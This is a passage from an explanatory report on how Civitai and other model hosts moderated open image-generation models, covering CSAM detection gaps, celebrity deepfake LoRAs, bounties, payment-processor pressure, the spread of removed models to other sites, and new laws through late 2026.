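The largest remaining gap was in hosting. Before publishing new models, Civitai did not test whether they could make abuse images, and it had not systematically tested the models already on the site. It relied on titles, tags, sample pictures and users' complaints, and acknowledged to Portnoff and Simpson that this could delay the discovery of harmful models. It planned to run each model on a separate group of GPUs with a fixed set of prompts and scan the results automatically. In July 2024 it hoped to have a trial version by the end of the year, but in April 2025 it still expected one "later this year". Civitai said the obstacle was hardware, but the law may be another. Meta told Thorn that federal law limits such testing, because attempting to create CSAM is illegal even to check a safety system.

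Civitai also had no reliable way to find and remove tools that digitally undress people in photographs, although its rules banned them. Moderators occasionally searched titles and descriptions by hand and had removed 19 such tools. Searches for abusive material on the site triggered no warning. Generated pictures carried a record of their origin only in metadata, which users can remove.

Civitai also did not compare uploads with the shared lists of known CSAM. These lists hold a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each image, so that a company can recognise a copy without keeping the original. Civitai had been seeking a licence for Microsoft's matching software since at least July 2024. Matching could catch real abuse images that people upload to train a model, but not newly generated pictures. Civitai had used other means to find 74 instances of CSAM in training sets for its on-site LoRA service,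 and had reported them all to NCMEC.

Thorn has since moved to annual reports, and companies choose whether to take part. As of August 2026, its progress page listed no reports for the period after April 2025. It is not publicly known whether Civitai ever launched its model tests.

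## What the episode shows about controlling open image models

By 2025 Civitai could scan every picture made on its own servers, but it had little control over what people did with the models they downloaded. Civitai's founder and one of its critics had already disagreed in December 2023 about whether a site should offer such models at all.

### Should a host offer models that people misuse?

Justin Maier thought that banning sexual content at the start would have held back the whole community. He told Goldman that he had grown up Mormon and was no fan of pornography, but that the people making it were improving models "in ways that kind of transcend that use case". He cited the New Testament parable in which pulling up the weeds too early would uproot the wheat as well. He thought Civitai's hobbyists had perhaps taken image generation further than Stability AI, the well-funded company behind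 Stable Diffusion. He said the "bad actors" were a small part of the site and made it an easy target.

The claim about progress is hard to test because nobody can rerun Civitai's first year without the pornography. Hobbyists did merge adult models into general ones, as Maier described, but the popular models that resulted also tended to show women undressed when users had not asked for it.

David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reached the opposite conclusion on 20 December. He had studied LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion online pictures and their captions that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other generators. He found 3,226 suspected items of CSAM, and outside checks had validated 1,008 of them. The suspected items made up only about one in 1.8 million entries, but the Stanford group thought they probably made it easier for models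 to produce abuse material, according to *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023). The images also repeated the harm to real victims, some of whom appeared many times.

LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, withdrew it the day before the study came out, but this did not change models already trained on it. Thiel therefore wanted "legitimate platforms" such as Civitai to stop offering versions of Stable Diffusion that lacked safeguards and that people often used to make abuse images. His main concern was an older version that Stability AI says it did not release.

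Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which had helped with the study, said of that version, "We can't take that back." Many people already had it on their own computers, and removing a file from a well-known site mostly hinders people who have not yet downloaded it. This is the best practical argument against Thiel's proposal. But the proposal was meant to hinder those people, who will probably look on the well-known sites first. Thiel hoped only to push the model into "the darkest corners of the internet", as O'Brien and Hadero put it.

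LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, made a broader case for openness than Maier did. He thought sharing the data would stop a few powerful companies from controlling AI, and that this would be both safer and fairer. Google built an image generator, Imagen, on a LAION dataset, but an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data, and in 2022 Google decided not to make the model public. Google could still withhold Imagen because nobody outside the company had a copy, an option developers give up when they share a model.

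### Models as content and as tools

A week before 404 Media's story, platform regulation scholars Gorwa and Veale submitted *Moderating model marketplaces* (2024), which uses Civitai as one of its case studies. They argue that such sites are a new kind of platform for user-generated content. People upload models for strangers to use, so the host faces the same questions about harmful material as a social network does.

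Models are harder to moderate than posts, however, because they are both content and tools. A model can memorise pictures from its training and reproduce them, so a host may be storing illegal or copyrighted material without knowing it. People also use models, often for purposes their makers did not intend. A single abusive picture harms the person it shows and may distress those who see it, but someone could connect a model to an automated system and spread its output across the internet. Moderators also cannot review everything a model might produce in the way they can review a picture.

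In 2022, Hugging Face had to decide publicly how to control access to a text model that a researcher had uploaded, which was trained on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. The company had no content policy that covered the case. Its chief executive at first suggested keeping the model online with warnings but disabling the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. The staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

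Gorwa and Veale described Civitai as less mature than Hugging Face and asked how it was handling sexual images made of people without their consent. They wrote that hosts were operating in "a sort of regulatory vacuum" and setting their own rules. They thought hosts could be a useful point of control through licences, limits on access, automated checks and open policy-making, but considered all of these measures limited.

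### How well Civitai's rules worked

Until May 2025, Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its site but allowed models that could make them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) calls this a loophole, since a model did not strictly break the rules as long as the pictures advertising it were not explicit.

The researchers collected the public records of all 34,439 Civitai models tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. The models had 14.9 million downloads in total, and 97 of the 100 most popular imitated individual women. One person imitated had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, and some makers needed only about 20 photographs to train a model. The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they inferred each model's purpose from its tags and description. Makers had tagged 14.5 percent of the models "sexy" but only 0.2 percent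 "nude". That may mean few were meant for pornography, or that makers had learned which words to avoid.

Hawkins and his co-authors then labelled 15,349 models by hand, all from two families of base model, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux. They found far more models of real people on Civitai than on Hugging Face:

| Models of identifiable people | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Among Stable Diffusion models | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
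| Among Flux models | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

Hugging Face had the stricter written rule, which banned content published without the consent of the people it represented. The rule may have helped, but the two samples differ because the researchers counted only LoRAs, the usual format for imitating a person, on Civitai and did not limit the Hugging Face sample in this way. Nearly 200 models of real people also stayed up on Hugging Face despite its rule, which suggests that the company mostly waited for complaints before acting.

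These figures are also relevant to Maier's claim that there were few bad actors. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a "Celebrity" model, on a site with about 3 million registered users. Half of them had uploaded only one, but one account had uploaded 975. Maier may have been right about the number of people, but a small group can supply a very large audience. Uploading a model of an actor is not in itself abuse, and nobody knows what people did with the models they downloaded.

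Civitai's bounties, which are paid requests, give some indication of what its users want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. The researchers used Civitai's image ratings to identify adult requests, had a language model sort the rest by theme, and checked possible deepfakes by hand. Nearly half of the requests were for adult content, and by September 2024 adult requests made up more than half of each week's total. The researchers confirmed that 323 requests (6.7 percent) were for deepfakes, including 289 for images or models of women.

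In August 2024 Civitai banned bounties for real people. Ghosh and colleagues report that such requests persisted and that some were still on the site when they wrote. They don't give separate counts for before and after the ban, so the ban may have reduced the number of requests, and some of the remaining pages may be old ones that Civitai never took down. Either way, Civitai had not fully enforced the ban, even though short written requests are much easier to check than models.

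An earlier safeguard was also applied inconsistently. Civitai put a notice on some bounties reminding users that only "worksafe" images of real people were allowed. The notice was missing from 41.7 percent of the explicit deepfake requests, compared with 14.4 percent of the others, though the first figure represents only ten of 24 requests.

### Who could make Civitai change

OctoML's exit in 2023 did not hold Civitai back for long, but payment companies proved harder to replace. In April 2025, their pressure led Civitai to ban depictions of self-harm and several kinds of sexual content, including depictions of incest. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai also stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

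Despite these concessions, Civitai lost its card processor the following month, and from 23 May users could no longer buy its virtual currency by card or start new memberships, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. That same week, Civitai banned models of real people altogether. According to 404 Media, its announcement cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the European Union's AI Act. Civitai told users it had to comply to "stay accessible to the wider public" and keep offering creators ways to earn.

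The payment companies were probably the more urgent reason. The Take It Down Act covers published intimate images, not models that could make them, and it gave platforms a year to set up a removal system. The loss of card payments took effect within days. Payment pressure also led Tensor.Art, a similar site, to "temporarily" restrict pornographic and celebrity models, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, so their makers could not simply move there.

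Payment companies had power over Civitai because the site cost money to run, but they had much less power over the volunteers who made its models. Tips for all the "Celebrity" models came to roughly $1,500, or about one cent for every hundred downloads, and the bounties Ghosh's team recorded paid out about $27,000 in total. Most makers earned almost nothing, so they would lose little if the payments stopped.

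Pressure also came from Stability AI, which made the base models and in July 2025 changed its terms to forbid sexually explicit uses. Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its generator the day before the change took effect, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). A licence can influence a known business with something to lose, even if it has little effect on an anonymous person at home.

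### Where the models went

Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models of real people, and users made copies during that time. It deleted at least 50,000 models. 404 Media then found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where people had reuploaded them under generic names, so visitors could not find them by searching for a celebrity.

The reporter found surviving copies of about a tenth of the files Civitai deleted. The true number must be higher, because he could count only the files he matched, and many others will be on private computers. The ban still made the files harder to get. Before it, anyone could type a famous name into Civitai's search box and download the result.

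Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and it is unclear whether the models broke its rules. The reporter saw nothing in its policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues had concluded that all such models probably broke the policy, because none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent from the people depicted. Moderators may well apply a rule unevenly if careful readers disagree this much about it.

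The largest study of how models spread is by Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*. They searched eight model-sharing sites for 99 keywords and used a language model to classify the results by their descriptions. They identified 23,947 models, posted between October 2022 and May 2026, whose makers advertised them for a use that at least one major site banned or restricted. Human reviewers agreed with the language model's classifications about 90 percent of the time. The definition is broad. Three-quarters of the models were for sexual content, much of it legal, and more than a third imitated copyrighted characters. The researchers also counted each version and copy separately.

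The classifier used by Wang's team put 1,105 models in a category for minors in sexual contexts. Hawkins and his co-authors had found no models designed for photorealistic images of minors and thought Civitai enforced its ban on them well. Both results can be right, because Wang's team included drawn styles and seven other sites and searched directly for prohibited uses, while the earlier study was looking for models of real people. Civitai's reports to Thorn also show that users still uploaded some models that broke the ban.

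Wang and colleagues describe a "sudden mass migration" after Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, an archive site that copies listings from other hosts added a large batch of Civitai models, which made up almost half of the study's models dated to that month. "Migration" is slightly misleading, since every model on the archive was a copy and makers had not necessarily left Civitai. They posted 451 new models of the studied types to Civitai in April and 446 in May. The rule change seems to have prompted people to save copies without deterring many from uploading.

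Civitai had removed 997 of the 8,318 models the researchers found on the archive. The archive mostly points to files stored elsewhere, so other hosts have some control over access to them. The researchers traced 3,820 of the files to Hugging Face, where just 424 accounts had uploaded them. Hugging Face could therefore make a large part of the collection much harder to obtain, though not erase it.

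Models also return as paid services. One company that generates images for other businesses offered 3,928 of the models in the study. OctoML was in much the same position in 2023. The company offering the 3,928 models does not publish usage figures, and many of them will have legal uses because the study's definition was broad.

Wang's team recommends that hosts share digital fingerprints of the models they remove. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn had proposed this in December 2023, when she told O'Brien and Hadero that it was "not currently happening". Civitai now has part of the system this would need. Since October 2026 it has refused to publish a file that is already live under another creator's name, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the site's announcements. This check protects creators from theft, but it could also block files that other hosts have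 banned. An exact fingerprint matches only an exact copy, so it would work best against the bulk reuploading seen in 2025.

### Closed services and the law

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still fail to control how people use it. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, to undress women in photographs and make sexualised images of children. The allegations seriously weaken the claim that closed models are safe by default, because people used Grok without downloading it and the company could have checked both their requests and the results. X later announced restrictions on editing pictures of real people. A company can impose such limits on all users of a closed service at once, which Stability AI could not do for copies of Stable Diffusion on home computers.

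Lawmakers have begun to fill the vacuum that Gorwa and Veale described, mostly by regulating images before tools. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not require a site to remove the model that made them. Hawkins and colleagues noted a similar gap in Britain's Online Safety Act, which covered sharing deepfakes but not making them.

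Newer measures deal with the tools themselves. In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill that would make it a crime to make, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images. In December 2026 the European Commission announced that an EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, had taken effect on 2 December. It is too early to know how regulators will apply the ban to sites that host models.

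Laws of this kind are easiest to apply when a tool has an obvious purpose, such as a LoRA advertised for making abuse images. The model in the OctoML co-founder's message was labeled "pretty SFW". A prosecutor would struggle to show that it was designed for abuse, and its maker may not have known what it could do.

### Civitai in late 2026

Civitai has responded to these pressures by splitting its site. After losing card payments, it opened a separate site for non-sexual content, Civitai Green, with its own currency. Civitai says this let it take cards again, through the payment company Stripe, because its partners could see how closely it controlled what appeared there. According to a competitor's marketing page, Sogni's *Civitai alternative* (2026), Civitai split again in April 2026, moving the full catalogue and the adult community to civitai.red, which took only cryptocurrency.

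According to the release notes, both sites were running in November. A model can have a separate title, description and cover on each, and Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content, but both listings are for the same model and share its files and download count. The split gives payment companies a cleaner site, but it does not change what a downloaded file can do. Even on the adult site, Civitai labels some base models "SFW only" because their makers' licences forbid sexual uses.

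In October Civitai asked users of both sites to accept new terms. On civitai.com, the new terms replaced a vague ban on showing minors in "dangerous, harmful or inappropriate situations" with specific bans on violence against them and on sexual content involving them "in any style". That wording covers drawings, which the "indistinguishable" clause in American law does not cover.

Two other recent changes could make moderation harder. In November Civitai began letting users hire approved creators to make a LoRA or a video, with payment held until the customer accepts the work. This service resembles the bounties, where Civitai had trouble enforcing its ban on requests for real people. And on 23 October, according to Releasebot, Civitai stopped checking the captions people use to train models on its site. It now checks only the trigger word, which a user types to activate what the model has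 learned, and it gave no reason for the change. Wagner and Cetinic had found terms for sexualised minors in captions.
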